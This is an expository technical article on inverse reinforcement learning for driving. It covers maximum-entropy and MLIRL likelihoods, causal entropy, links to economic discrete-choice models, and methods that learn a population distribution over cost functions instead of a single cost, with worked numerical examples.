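# Learning a distribution over cost functions from demonstrations

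## Inferring a cost from demonstrations, and when one cost is too few

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and looks for behaviour that maximises the total, whereas the inverse problem is to find the reward from the behaviour. Engineers use these methods when a task, such as driving, is easy to show but hard to specify, and when a machine has to predict what the people around it will do next. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples of the same problem outside robotics, including a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health researcher who studies how physicians weigh risk against benefit.

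Research on driving usually uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Most methods infer a single cost function from all the data. Some infer several cost functions with a probability for each, or a continuous distribution over cost functions, because people differ and the same person can want different things at different times.

### States, actions and weights

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models someone acting repeatedly in a changing environment. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution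 over actions. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + … . A trajectory, or demonstration, is a recorded sequence of one demonstrator's states and actions.

Car-following makes a convenient example. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, model a driver behind another car in a single lane. The state contains the gap between the cars and their two speeds, and the action is the driver's acceleration. A driver doing 22 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car doing 20, will be 29.8 metres behind it a tenth of a second later. None of this arithmetic depends on what the driver wants. Preferences come in through features, which are measured quantities of a trajectory. For steady following, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma use four, each added up over one second of driving:

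- the square of the acceleration, which is large for jerky driving;
- the squared difference between the driver's speed and a desired speed, which they set to the highest speed of the traffic ahead;
- the squared difference between the driver's speed and that of the car in front;
- the squared difference between the actual gap and a target gap, which grows with speed.

The cost of a trajectory is then the weighted sum θ·f, where f lists the features and θ lists the weights.

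Suppose the car ahead slows down, and the driver's cost depends only on acceleration, desired speed and gap. In this invented example, firm braking scores 8 on acceleration, 4 on speed and 2 on gap, while easing off scores 2, 3 and 10. With weights θ = (1, 1, 1), the totals are 14 and 15, so the driver brakes. With θ = (2, 1, 1), for a driver who cares more about comfort, the totals are 22 and 17, so the driver eases off. θ sets the trade-off between comfort, speed and distance. If the driver always takes the option with the lowest total, only the ratios of the weights matter, since θ = (2, 2, 2) doubles both totals and leads to the same choice as (1, 1, 1). A large weight doesn't by itself mean a strong preference, because the features have different units, and a gap in feet would need a different weight from a gap in metres.

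### The inverse problem and its many answers

To infer θ, an observer has to work backwards from the driver's choices. If the driver brakes firmly, the observer learns only that braking cost no more than easing off, which with the numbers above means 8θ(gap) ≥ 6θ(acceleration) + θ(speed). This inequality rules out some weights but leaves infinitely many others. Further observations add more inequalities, but they help only when the driver faces a real trade-off. A driver who cruises behind a steady leader, at exactly the target gap and the desired speed, scores zero on every feature. Any θ without negative entries makes that behaviour optimal, so observing hours of it would not narrow down the weights any further.

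Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), describing it as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Related problems are older. The inverse optimal control problem dates to Kalman in 1964, according to course slides from McGill University (2024). Economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare that literature with inverse reinforcement learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

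The main difficulty is that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. In the extreme case, every state has the same reward c, so every state has a long-run value of c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition that Ng and Russell's analysis rests on. When the reward depends only on the state, a policy is optimal if its action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. When all states are equally valuable, every action meets this condition, so every policy is optimal, including one that drives into the car in front. More data cannot solve this problem. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the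 reward.

The constant reward is at least easy to exclude. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (its title in full) 

points out that the example fails under maximum-entropy models, in which the demonstrator favours better actions without always taking the best one; there a constant reward predicts actions picked at random. Subtler ambiguities survive. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of rewards that produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour once the environment changes.

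Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Choosing one reward that fits can be enough for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that its algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The ambiguity does more harm when comparing the costs of two drivers, because a method that picks arbitrarily among equally good answers can return different costs for drivers who want exactly the same thing.

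### The assumption of a single cost

Most methods make a further assumption, and it is easy to miss because it lies in how they pool the data. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, write it out. Given M demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_M, the traditional approach chooses

θ* = arg max over θ of P(ξ₁ | θ) × P(ξ₂ | θ) × … × P(ξ_M | θ),

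where P(ξ | θ) is the probability of a demonstration under the weights θ. The same θ appears in every factor. Whoever produced the demonstrations, and whenever, the method treats them as the work of one set of preferences.

People can share a single cost and still behave differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists account for varied choices under a common reward by adding to the reward of each action a random shock that the person choosing can see and the observer cannot. Two people in the same situation can then act differently because they drew different shocks. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, this model and the maximum-entropy model of inverse reinforcement learning predict the same behaviour. Variation alone is therefore no evidence against a single cost. Persistent variation is better evidence, because the standard shocks are independent from one moment to the next and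 do not readily explain a driver who keeps a short gap on every trip.

The assumption is still common and can work well. Kang's standard setup in 2026, for example, draws its data from a single expert policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the global quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But a function that recommends good routes for travellers overall does not necessarily describe what each of them wanted.

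The assumption is most clearly wrong when several people supply the data. In Sun and colleagues' example of a motorway merge, a conservative driver yields to the car going straight, while an aggressive one tends to pass first. Recordings from public roads mix such drivers without labels. A single θ fitted to the mixture represents average behaviour, which may be a course between yielding and passing that neither driver would take. Fitting a separate θ to each person does not always solve the problem. Choi and Kim point out in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) that one person may supply too little data for a reliable estimate.

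One person's aims also change from day to day. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting on another. Ozkan and colleagues had one driver repeat each of nine simulated scenarios 30 times, and the speeds and accelerations still differed between runs of the same scenario. They take this as a sign of rich driving preferences, but the repetitions alone don't rule out unsteady pedal control or growing practice with the simulator.

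Finally, preferences may shift within a trip, as when the driver learns halfway that the meeting has moved forward. Choi and Kim rule this out by assuming one reward for each whole trajectory. Sun and colleagues make the same assumption when they learn costs, but their predictor keeps re-estimating the cost from recent observations, so it can follow a driver whose preferences change. Ozkan and colleagues cut their recordings into three-second segments and fit separate weights to each.

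The number of cost functions needed to explain a dataset depends partly on what the state includes. If it includes the minutes until a driver's next meeting, a single cost function can explain why the same driver is relaxed on Saturday and hasty on Monday. Someone recording traffic from the roadside can't observe that variable, so the same driver appears to be two drivers with different costs.

### The first methods with several costs

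Two responses appeared in 2011. In one, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues considered surveillance in a train station, where some people buy tickets and go to their trains while others wait in a visible place to pick up a passenger. Earlier work on learning from several experts had mostly assumed that the experts shared the same reward but differed in reliability. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues instead assumed a small number K of intentions, each with its own weights. They used expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which intention lay behind each trajectory and refitting the weights.

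Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave each demonstration its own reward. They treated these rewards as draws from an unknown population distribution, so that evidence about some demonstrators informs the estimates for the rest. Their model covers both one expert performing different tasks and different experts attempting the same task. They hoped to use it to study the motives of subjects in behavioural experiments.

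Choi and Kim pointed out that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did not try to group demonstrations that probably came from the same reward, and that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues needed the user to fix K beforehand. Choi and Kim's model groups demonstrations, infers the number of groups from the data, and allows a new demonstration to have a reward unlike any seen before. In the same year, Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the observations themselves into smaller groups, arguing that each group needs a much simpler reward to explain it than the full set does.

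### Two methods with one name

In later work, "stochastic inverse reinforcement learning" refers to two different methods. In *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ju (2019) addresses the problem that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Ju fits a probability distribution over reward weights to many subsets of the demonstrations, and this distribution can generate alternative solutions. Ju tests the method in a small grid world with 20 demonstrations from a single optimal policy for a known reward, so any spread it finds there cannot reflect demonstrators with different aims.

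Ozkan, Rocque and Ma, who do not cite Ju, start from the variety in a single driver's behaviour. They fit one cost to each short segment of driving, then fit a distribution to those costs to describe the driver. "Stochastic" therefore refers to variation in the demonstrator in their method and to alternative explanations of the data in Ju's, so only the authors' names reliably distinguish the two methods.

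Two other works use similar terms for different ideas. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for a given action in a given state is random, an idea motivated partly by trial-to-trial variation in dopamine signals. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although the method maximizes the entropy of a distribution over trajectories.

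## How likely a demonstration is under one cost

Comparing cost functions requires P(ξ | θ), the probability of a recorded trajectory ξ if a given θ had produced it. Sun and colleagues include this factor in the product they write out for the single-cost assumption. The likelihood has to allow for imperfect choices while making lower-cost trajectories more probable than higher-cost ones. If it assumed that drivers always took the lowest-cost trajectory, P(ξ | θ) would be zero for every other trajectory, and a single late touch of the brake would rule out weights that fit the rest of the drive well.

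Most methods that learn several costs build on one of two likelihoods. The maximum-entropy model assigns a probability to each whole trajectory. Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL) assigns a probability to each action and multiplies these probabilities along the trajectory.

### Deriving the maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on an observation by Abbeel and Ng. Cost is a weighted sum of features, so a model that produces the same average features as the driver's demonstrations also has the same average cost under the driver's true weights, whatever those are. Matching the averages is therefore enough to perform as well as the driver. But many distributions over trajectories have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues picked the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ), which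 measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others in ways that the features don't justify.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, which treats prediction as a game against an adversary who chooses the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The maximum-entropy distribution minimizes the predictor's worst-case expected log loss in this game.

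The derivation is short when actions fully determine the trajectory and the number of trajectories is finite. Let f̃ be the average features of the demonstrations. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ p(ξ) = 1 and Σ p(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃. Attach a multiplier η to the first constraint and a vector of multipliers λ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each p(ξ) to zero:

−log p(ξ) − 1 − η − λ·f(ξ) = 0.

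So p(ξ) is proportional to exp(−λ·f(ξ)). The multipliers on the feature constraint play the part of the cost weights, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. Writing them as βθ gives

p(ξ | θ) = exp(−βθ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(−βθ·f(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′.

Trajectories with equal costs are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e^β. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the driver prefers low cost. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the lowest-cost trajectories. The data determine only the product βθ, and Ziebart and colleagues in effect set β to 1. The normalizer Z takes the most computation because it covers every trajectory the driver could have taken. The model is still used in this form, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference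 using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

### Expected features minus observed features

The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is L(θ) = −βθ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is −β times the average of f under the model, so

∇L(θ) = β(E_θ[f] − f̃).

If the model's driver accelerates harder than the recorded drivers do, the weight on acceleration should go up. (For rewards the sign reverses, and the gradient is observed minus expected.) At the maximum, the expected and observed features are equal, so maximising the likelihood and matching the features give the same θ. The second derivative is −β² times the covariance matrix of the features under the model. It is never positive, so a search can't get stuck at a lower local peak. The likelihood is flat in any direction along which all the available trajectories score the same, and the data don't determine θ in that direction.

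An invented example illustrates the gradient. A driver behind a slowing car can brake firmly, brake moderately or ease off, and the cost depends only on acceleration and gap. Of ten recorded drivers, two braked firmly, six braked moderately and two eased off, so the observed averages are 4.4 for acceleration and 5.4 for gap. The example uses β = 1 and starts from θ = (1, 1).

| | Acceleration | Gap | Observed share | Model at θ = (1, 1) | After one step | At the maximum |
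|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm braking | 8 | 2 | 20% | 25.9% | 16.6% | 20% |
| Moderate braking | 4 | 5 | 60% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 60% |
| Easing off | 2 | 10 | 20% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 20% |

The three initial costs are 10, 9 and 12. The model's expected features are 4.97 and 4.40, and the gradient is (0.57, −1.00). The model brakes too hard and keeps too close to the target gap, so the acceleration weight should rise and the gap weight should fall. A step of one tenth of the gradient gives θ = (1.06, 0.90), where the expected features are 4.52 and 4.85, closer to the observed values. Further steps converge on θ = (0.63, 0.47), where the model reproduces the observed shares exactly, but only because two weights are enough to set three probabilities that sum to one. With thousands of possible trajectories and four features, the fitted model matches the average features but may get the share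 of any particular trajectory quite wrong.

Suppose that, with the same three options, half the drivers always brake firmly and the other half always ease off. Weights of (0.1, 1) explain the first group and (1, 0.1) the second. No driver chose moderate braking, so under this likelihood a single θ fitted to both groups has to give it the highest cost, which requires both weights to be negative. That θ describes a driver who prefers hard braking and bad gaps. If the method forbids negative weights, the best fit is θ = (0, 0), which expresses no preference among the three options.

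### Computing the expected features

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is infeasible for a city's roads. Ziebart and colleagues used dynamic programming. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination and computes a partial Z for each road segment, which is the total weight of all the ways to continue from there. Ratios of these partial sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the starting point then uses the turn probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment. Multiplying these by the segments' features and summing gives E_θ[f]. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that the published algorithm yields only approximate gradients, which makes the learned rewards worse, and replaces it with a new forward-backward recursion.

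They applied maximum entropy to the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and learned a single set of weights for all the drivers. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most probable route matched 78.8 percent of the route the driver took, measured by distance. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4 percent, and a rival model that assigns probabilities to each turn separately matched 77.3 percent. The two probabilistic models differed more in the probability they gave to recorded routes. The average log probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the rival, so a typical route was nearly three times as probable under maximum entropy.

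### When outcomes are partly random

The derivation assumed that the driver's actions alone determine the trajectory. If random events also affect the trajectory, its probability depends on them too. The 2008 model accounts for this by multiplying exp(−θ·f) by the probabilities of those events. This is an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues justified by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

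The approximation goes wrong when the driver has to decide whether to take a risk. Suppose that overtaking costs 0 if a gap in the traffic stays open and 6 if it closes, with equal chances, and that waiting costs 2. Overtaking then costs 3 on average, so waiting is better. The 2008 formula gives overtaking a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.50 and waiting a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so it predicts that the driver overtakes 79 percent of the time. Almost all of overtaking's weight comes from the case where the gap stays open, as though the driver could choose that outcome. Even an infinite cost for a closed gap would leave the prediction at 79 percent.

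Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to the entropy of whole trajectories, which is the sum of two parts, the uncertainty in the driver's actions and the uncertainty in the environment's responses. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the part that concerns actions, measuring the uncertainty of each action given what the person has been able to see so far. They called this causal entropy, because future states cannot influence earlier actions. The resulting model works backwards in time:

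Q(s, a) = −θ·f(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) over all actions a,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of taking action a now, and V is the value of being in state s. The model now averages over random outcomes before taking the exponential, so it gives overtaking a weight of e⁻³ and a probability of 27 percent. If a driver behaved this way, fitting the 2008 formula with the costs of overtaking held fixed would give waiting a cost of about −0.3, which would imply that the driver likes to wait.

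The gradient is still the expected features minus the observed features. When actions fully determine the next state, the environment's part of the entropy is zero, and the 2008 and 2010 models are the same.

### MLIRL: one action at a time

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues took a simpler route to a likelihood. They assumed that the expert randomises at each step, and that better actions are more probable according to a softmax rule,

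π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The values Q come from a modified Bellman equation. In the ordinary one, the value of the next state is that of the best action there. MLIRL replaces this maximum with an average weighted by the softmax probabilities:

Q(s, a) = −θ·f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′).

The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum of log π(a | s) over every recorded step. The algorithm starts with random weights θ, solves for Q, moves θ slightly up the gradient of the log-likelihood, and repeats. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set β to 0.5 and approximated Q by applying the equation 100 times, a method called value iteration. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes a closely related algorithm that also multiplies the softmax probabilities of the recorded state-action pairs and uses gradient ascent.

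For a driver who chooses once among the three trajectories in the table, Q is −θ·f, and MLIRL gives the same probabilities and gradient as maximum entropy. With β = 0.5, the fitted weights would double and nothing else would change. The two methods differ when the driver makes several choices in sequence. A change in θ then alters all future values and the future policy inside the average, so the MLIRL gradient is no longer just a difference of features, and the likelihood may have more than one peak.

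They also differ in how much value they give to having options. If two actions in a state are both worth 2, the softmax average is 2, while the maximum-entropy value with β = 1 is log(2e²) ≈ 2.69. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the consequence in 2008 with three equally good routes from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own road, and routes 1 and 2 share a road before they split. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn, such as MLIRL, splits them evenly at A and again at the fork, so route 3 gets 50 percent and routes 1 and 2 get 25 percent each.

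Ziebart and colleagues considered this a defect, because the best policy may not be the most probable, and equally good policies can have different probabilities. The objection is strongest when the routes are distinct. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, a driver may well think of them as one route, and then the even three-way split looks odd. The right split depends on whether people choose routes or turns, which can't be determined from either model.

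Maximum likelihood can also treat a coincidence as a preference when demonstrations are scarce. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave MLIRL a single path across a 5 × 5 grid, a shortest path to the goal that avoided some puddles. There were many shortest paths, so the demonstrator could have missed the puddles by chance. MLIRL still assigned puddles a lower reward than dry ground, because an aversion to puddles makes that path more probable. Maximum likelihood always favors explanations in which the demonstrated behavior was intended, and a single demonstration provides no evidence that it was a coincidence.

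### The 16 × 16 grid comparison

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms on a single expert in a 16 × 16 grid divided into 16 square regions, each with its own randomly chosen reward. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. They computed the optimal policy, gave the algorithms trajectories of at most 60 steps from it, and repeated the experiment five times. With 30 or more trajectories, MLIRL earned more reward than the other six. Maximum entropy lagged behind, which they attributed to the short trajectories. They suggested that it suits very long demonstrations.

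Two features of the test make that explanation uncertain. The grid had random transitions, for which the 2008 model is only approximate. And when an algorithm returned a reward, the test turned it into behaviour using the softmax policy that MLIRL assumes during learning, which may have given MLIRL an advantage. But maximum entropy did much better in a highway simulation with longer trajectories, where Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used both methods to sort drivers by intention. That simulation also had random transitions, so its result supports trajectory length as the cause, though the task differed in other ways too. The grid experiment is good evidence that MLIRL can learn from a modest number of short demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence against maximum entropy and doesn't test the causal version.

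### The same model in economics

Economists derived the softmax by assuming that people make no mistakes. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always takes the action with the highest sum of value Q(s, a) and taste shock ε(a). The choice looks random only because the observer can't see the shocks.

The shocks are usually assumed to be independent and to follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ) before centring. Kang shows that the highest total of value plus shock then has a Gumbel distribution too. If the actions have values Q₁, Q₂, …, the probability that all the totals fall below x is the product of the terms exp(−exp(Qᵢ − x)), which equals exp(−e⁻ˣ Σ exp Qᵢ). This is the original distribution shifted by log Σ exp Qᵢ. Once the shocks are centred on zero, the average of the highest total is log Σ exp Qᵢ, which is V in the causal-entropy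 model, and the probability that action i has the highest total is exp Qᵢ / Σ exp Qⱼ. With a discount factor in both models, the equations for Q and π are identical, so the models predict the same behaviour.

The equivalence holds for maximum causal entropy but not for MLIRL. A person who will see tomorrow's shocks before making tomorrow's choice gains from having more options, since one of them may turn out well. The log-sum formula includes that gain, but MLIRL's average leaves it out. Kang proves that repeatedly applying the log-sum equation converges to a unique solution, while Babeş-Vroman and colleagues left open whether MLIRL's equation converges over an infinite horizon.

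The two traditions interpret the randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer treat departures from the best action as mistakes, whereas Rawat and Rust regard them as sensible responses to things the observer has missed. Rawat and Rust also see no clear reason, from an economist's standpoint, why people should care about the entropy of their behaviour.

Estimation is much the same in both fields. In the nested fixed-point method, which Rawat and Rust describe, an outer loop adjusts θ to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop solves for Q at each trial value of θ. Hotz and Miller's alternative avoids the repeated solving by estimating the choice probabilities π directly from the data, then using them to calculate the values. It is somewhat less precise because the estimates of π are noisy.

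### Approximating Z in continuous problems

When a driver chooses a continuous acceleration ten times a second, Z becomes an integral over ten dimensions for a one-second drive and a hundred for a ten-second drive. Dynamic programming on a grid is infeasible, so every practical method approximates the integral.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replaced the cost near each demonstration with a quadratic function, which turns Z into a Gaussian integral with a known answer. Let u be the list of d actions in a demonstration, g the gradient of its cost with respect to u, and H the matrix of second derivatives. With β = 1, and with signs changed from rewards to costs, the log-likelihood is

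log p(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term penalises demonstrations that lie on a slope, where a small change of action would have lowered the cost. The second term is larger for cost functions that place the demonstration in a steep valley, where deviations would have raised the cost sharply. For a single action u with cost θ(u − u*)², where u* is the ideal action, the approximation is exact and the best θ is 1/(2v), where v is the average squared deviation from u*. For example, v = 0.5 gives θ = 1, and steadier driving with v = 0.125 gives θ = 4.

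Because the method compares the demonstration only with nearby alternatives, the demonstration has to be only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly on a poor route. For the same reason, the routes that the driver turned down have no effect on the fit. The formula also fails if the demonstration lies on a ridge of the cost instead of in a valley. To prevent this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial term to the cost at the start of the search, then shrink the term to zero.

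*A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) reduces computation by replacing the expected features with the features of the single most likely trajectory. Each step then requires solving one ordinary planning problem and no integral. The substitution is accurate when nearly all the probability lies close to that trajectory, but otherwise it introduces a bias. At the correct weights in the table above, (0.63, 0.47), the most likely trajectory is moderate braking, with features (4, 5), while the observed averages are (4.4, 5.4). The true gradient is zero there, but the approximate gradient is (−0.4, −0.4), which lowers both weights.

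The error doesn't cancel out later in the search. Using the lowest-cost trajectory amounts to minimising how much more the demonstrations cost than that trajectory, and θ = (0, 0) makes this difference zero. In the one-action example, the lowest-cost trajectory has a squared deviation of 0, so the approximate gradient is −v at every positive weight and drives θ to zero. The method therefore needs a constraint on the size of the weights or early stopping, and the scale of the learned weights depends on that choice. Ordinary scatter in the demonstrations, which the full likelihood treats as noise, distorts the weights.

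Sampling replaces the integral with a sum over a finite set of trajectories. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sums over a limited number of feasible trajectories. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl generate 50 trajectories by perturbing the demonstration, then repeatedly add the trajectory that is optimal under the current cost estimate. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which takes small steps towards lower cost and adds random noise. In the long run, it visits trajectories in proportion to exp(−cost).

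The sum depends heavily on which alternatives are sampled. If half the samples brake late, late braking makes up half the terms, regardless of its share of what the driver could have done. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each term by the probability of drawing that sample, but no correction can account for alternatives missing from the set.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, use about as few samples as possible. In each round, their algorithm finds the optimal trajectory under the current weights and adds it to Z, where trajectories that are already improbable under those weights count for little. In tests with a simulated point moving around obstacles, they kept only the most recent trajectory in Z, so they compared the demonstration with one alternative. The search finished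 after six rounds with one obstacle and after two rounds with four or five. They also ran two sampling methods for comparison. One failed to learn to avoid obstacles, and in the four-obstacle test the other learned a cost that left the point stuck when it started behind the obstacles.

Mehrdad and colleagues acknowledge that with a finite set of trajectories, some trajectory outside the set may be more probable than the demonstration. They guard against this by accepting new weights only if the resulting optimal trajectory moves closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. This is reasonable when the aim is to find one cost that reproduces one demonstration. But comparing how well two costs explain the same driver requires the value of Z under each, and a sum with two terms estimates Z poorly.

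## Making the cost itself a random variable

Maximum entropy and MLIRL both take the weights θ as given. A model in which people have different weights needs a second probability distribution, G, which gives the share of the population that holds each θ. The model first draws a demonstrator's weights θ from G, then draws that person's trajectory ξ from p(ξ | θ). Sun and colleagues write the first step as θ ∼ G_φ, where φ denotes the parameters of G, such as its mean and spread.

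An observer sees ξ but never θ. The probability of ξ therefore has to be an average over all the weights that might lie behind it, with common weights counting for more. For M demonstrators who act independently, the likelihood of the data is the product of these averages:

L(G) = ∫ p(ξ₁ | θ) dG(θ) × ∫ p(ξ₂ | θ) dG(θ) × … × ∫ p(ξ_M | θ) dG(θ).

Statisticians call this a marginal likelihood, because it integrates out the weights. We now estimate G. If G consists of a few values of θ with a share for each, every integral becomes a weighted sum, and the model is a mixture. If G puts all its probability on one value θ*, each integral equals p(ξ | θ*), and L(G) becomes the single-cost product. Single-cost inference therefore maximises the same function, but only over populations in which everyone has the same θ. Allowing more populations can't lower the maximum, so a better fit to the training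 data is no evidence that people differ, though better prediction of held-out trips is some evidence.

### When the weights change

The formula for L(G) draws new weights for every demonstration. If person i supplied several demonstrations and wanted the same thing in all of them, that person's factor should be

∫ p(ξᵢ₁ | θ) × p(ξᵢ₂ | θ) × … dG(θ),

with one integral around the whole product. A separate integral for each trip would describe someone whose preferences on Tuesday reveal nothing about Wednesday's. The modeller has to choose how often θ changes, and the choice can be a person, a trajectory, a segment of a trajectory or a single step. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, relaxes the usual assumptions in two stages, with data from students using tutoring software and from hospitals. The first stage lets different demonstrations have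 different rewards, and the second lets the reward change within a demonstration.

The finer the unit, the harder it is to separate a change of preference from noise. Rawat and Rust derive the softmax by integrating over taste shocks, which are rewards redrawn at every step. The boundary between p(ξ | θ) and G is thus partly a convention. Variation that lasts less than the chosen unit goes into the likelihood, and variation that lasts at least as long goes into G.

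### One choice per person, or four

An invented example shows the effect of the choice of unit. Suppose people choose between two options, and option 2 costs 2 more than option 1 for half of them and 2 less for the other half. With β = 1, people in the first group pick option 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and those in the second group with probability 0.12.

Suppose each person chooses once. Across the population, the probability of option 1 is ½ × 0.88 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.5. The best single cost makes the options equally good, so it predicts the same probability but describes every person as indifferent. The two models give every possible dataset the same probability, so observing more people would not help to tell them apart.

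If each person keeps the same weights across four choices, the probability that someone picks option 1 every time is ½ × 0.88⁴ + ½ × 0.12⁴ = 0.30 in the two-type population, but 0.5⁴ = 0.06 under the single cost. The probabilities differ because a person's choices are independent under the single cost but correlated in the two-type population, where someone who has picked option 1 three times will probably pick it again.

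| Times a person picks option 1 | Two types | Single cost | Smooth spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.0% | 6.3% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 37.5% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 13.4% |
| 0 | 30.0% | 6.3% | 30.8% |

Rejecting the single cost doesn't require many people. If the two-type model is true, each person's four choices multiply the odds in its favour by about 2 on average, so ten people typically give odds of about a thousand to one. But the records have to show who made which choice, because shuffling the forty choices and dropping the names removes this evidence.

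The last column of the table describes a third population, in which the probability of picking option 1 varies continuously from person to person, following a symmetric beta distribution with the same variance as the two-type population. With one, two or three choices per person, data from the two populations have exactly the same distribution. With four, the distributions differ slightly, mostly in how many people split their choices evenly, and it takes about 340 people to tell the populations apart at odds of a thousand to one. Detecting that people differ takes much less data than determining whether they fall into types. Whether data can settle such questions at all is a matter of identifiability.

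A dataset with one demonstration per person can still be evidence against a particular single cost. In the earlier braking example, half the drivers always braked firmly and half always eased off, and no sensible weights on acceleration and gap could reproduce that pattern. But a single cost with a separate term for each manoeuvre could. With one demonstration each, the evidence that people have different costs therefore depends on having the right features. Correlation among one person's repeated choices, by contrast, rules out every single cost under which those choices are independent.

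### Three distributions with similar names

A reader who meets the phrase "a distribution over rewards" can't tell from the phrase alone what varies. The literature uses three probability distributions:

- The trajectory distribution p(ξ | θ) describes how varied behaviour is under one cost. This is the distribution whose entropy the maximum-entropy method maximises.
- The posterior distribution p(θ | data) describes what a learner believes about one true cost after seeing demonstrations. Its spread measures ignorance.
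- The population distribution G describes how true costs vary across people, trips or moments. Its spread is a fact about the demonstrators.

More data narrow the posterior, but not the trajectory distribution or the population distribution G. In the two-option example, a person from the first group has a true cost difference of 2. The posterior for that difference has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 after 100 choices and roughly 0.03 after 10,000. The trajectory distribution doesn't narrow, because this person still picks option 2 in 12 percent of cases. Observing more people can make a learner more certain about G, but half the population still has a difference of +2 and half has −2.

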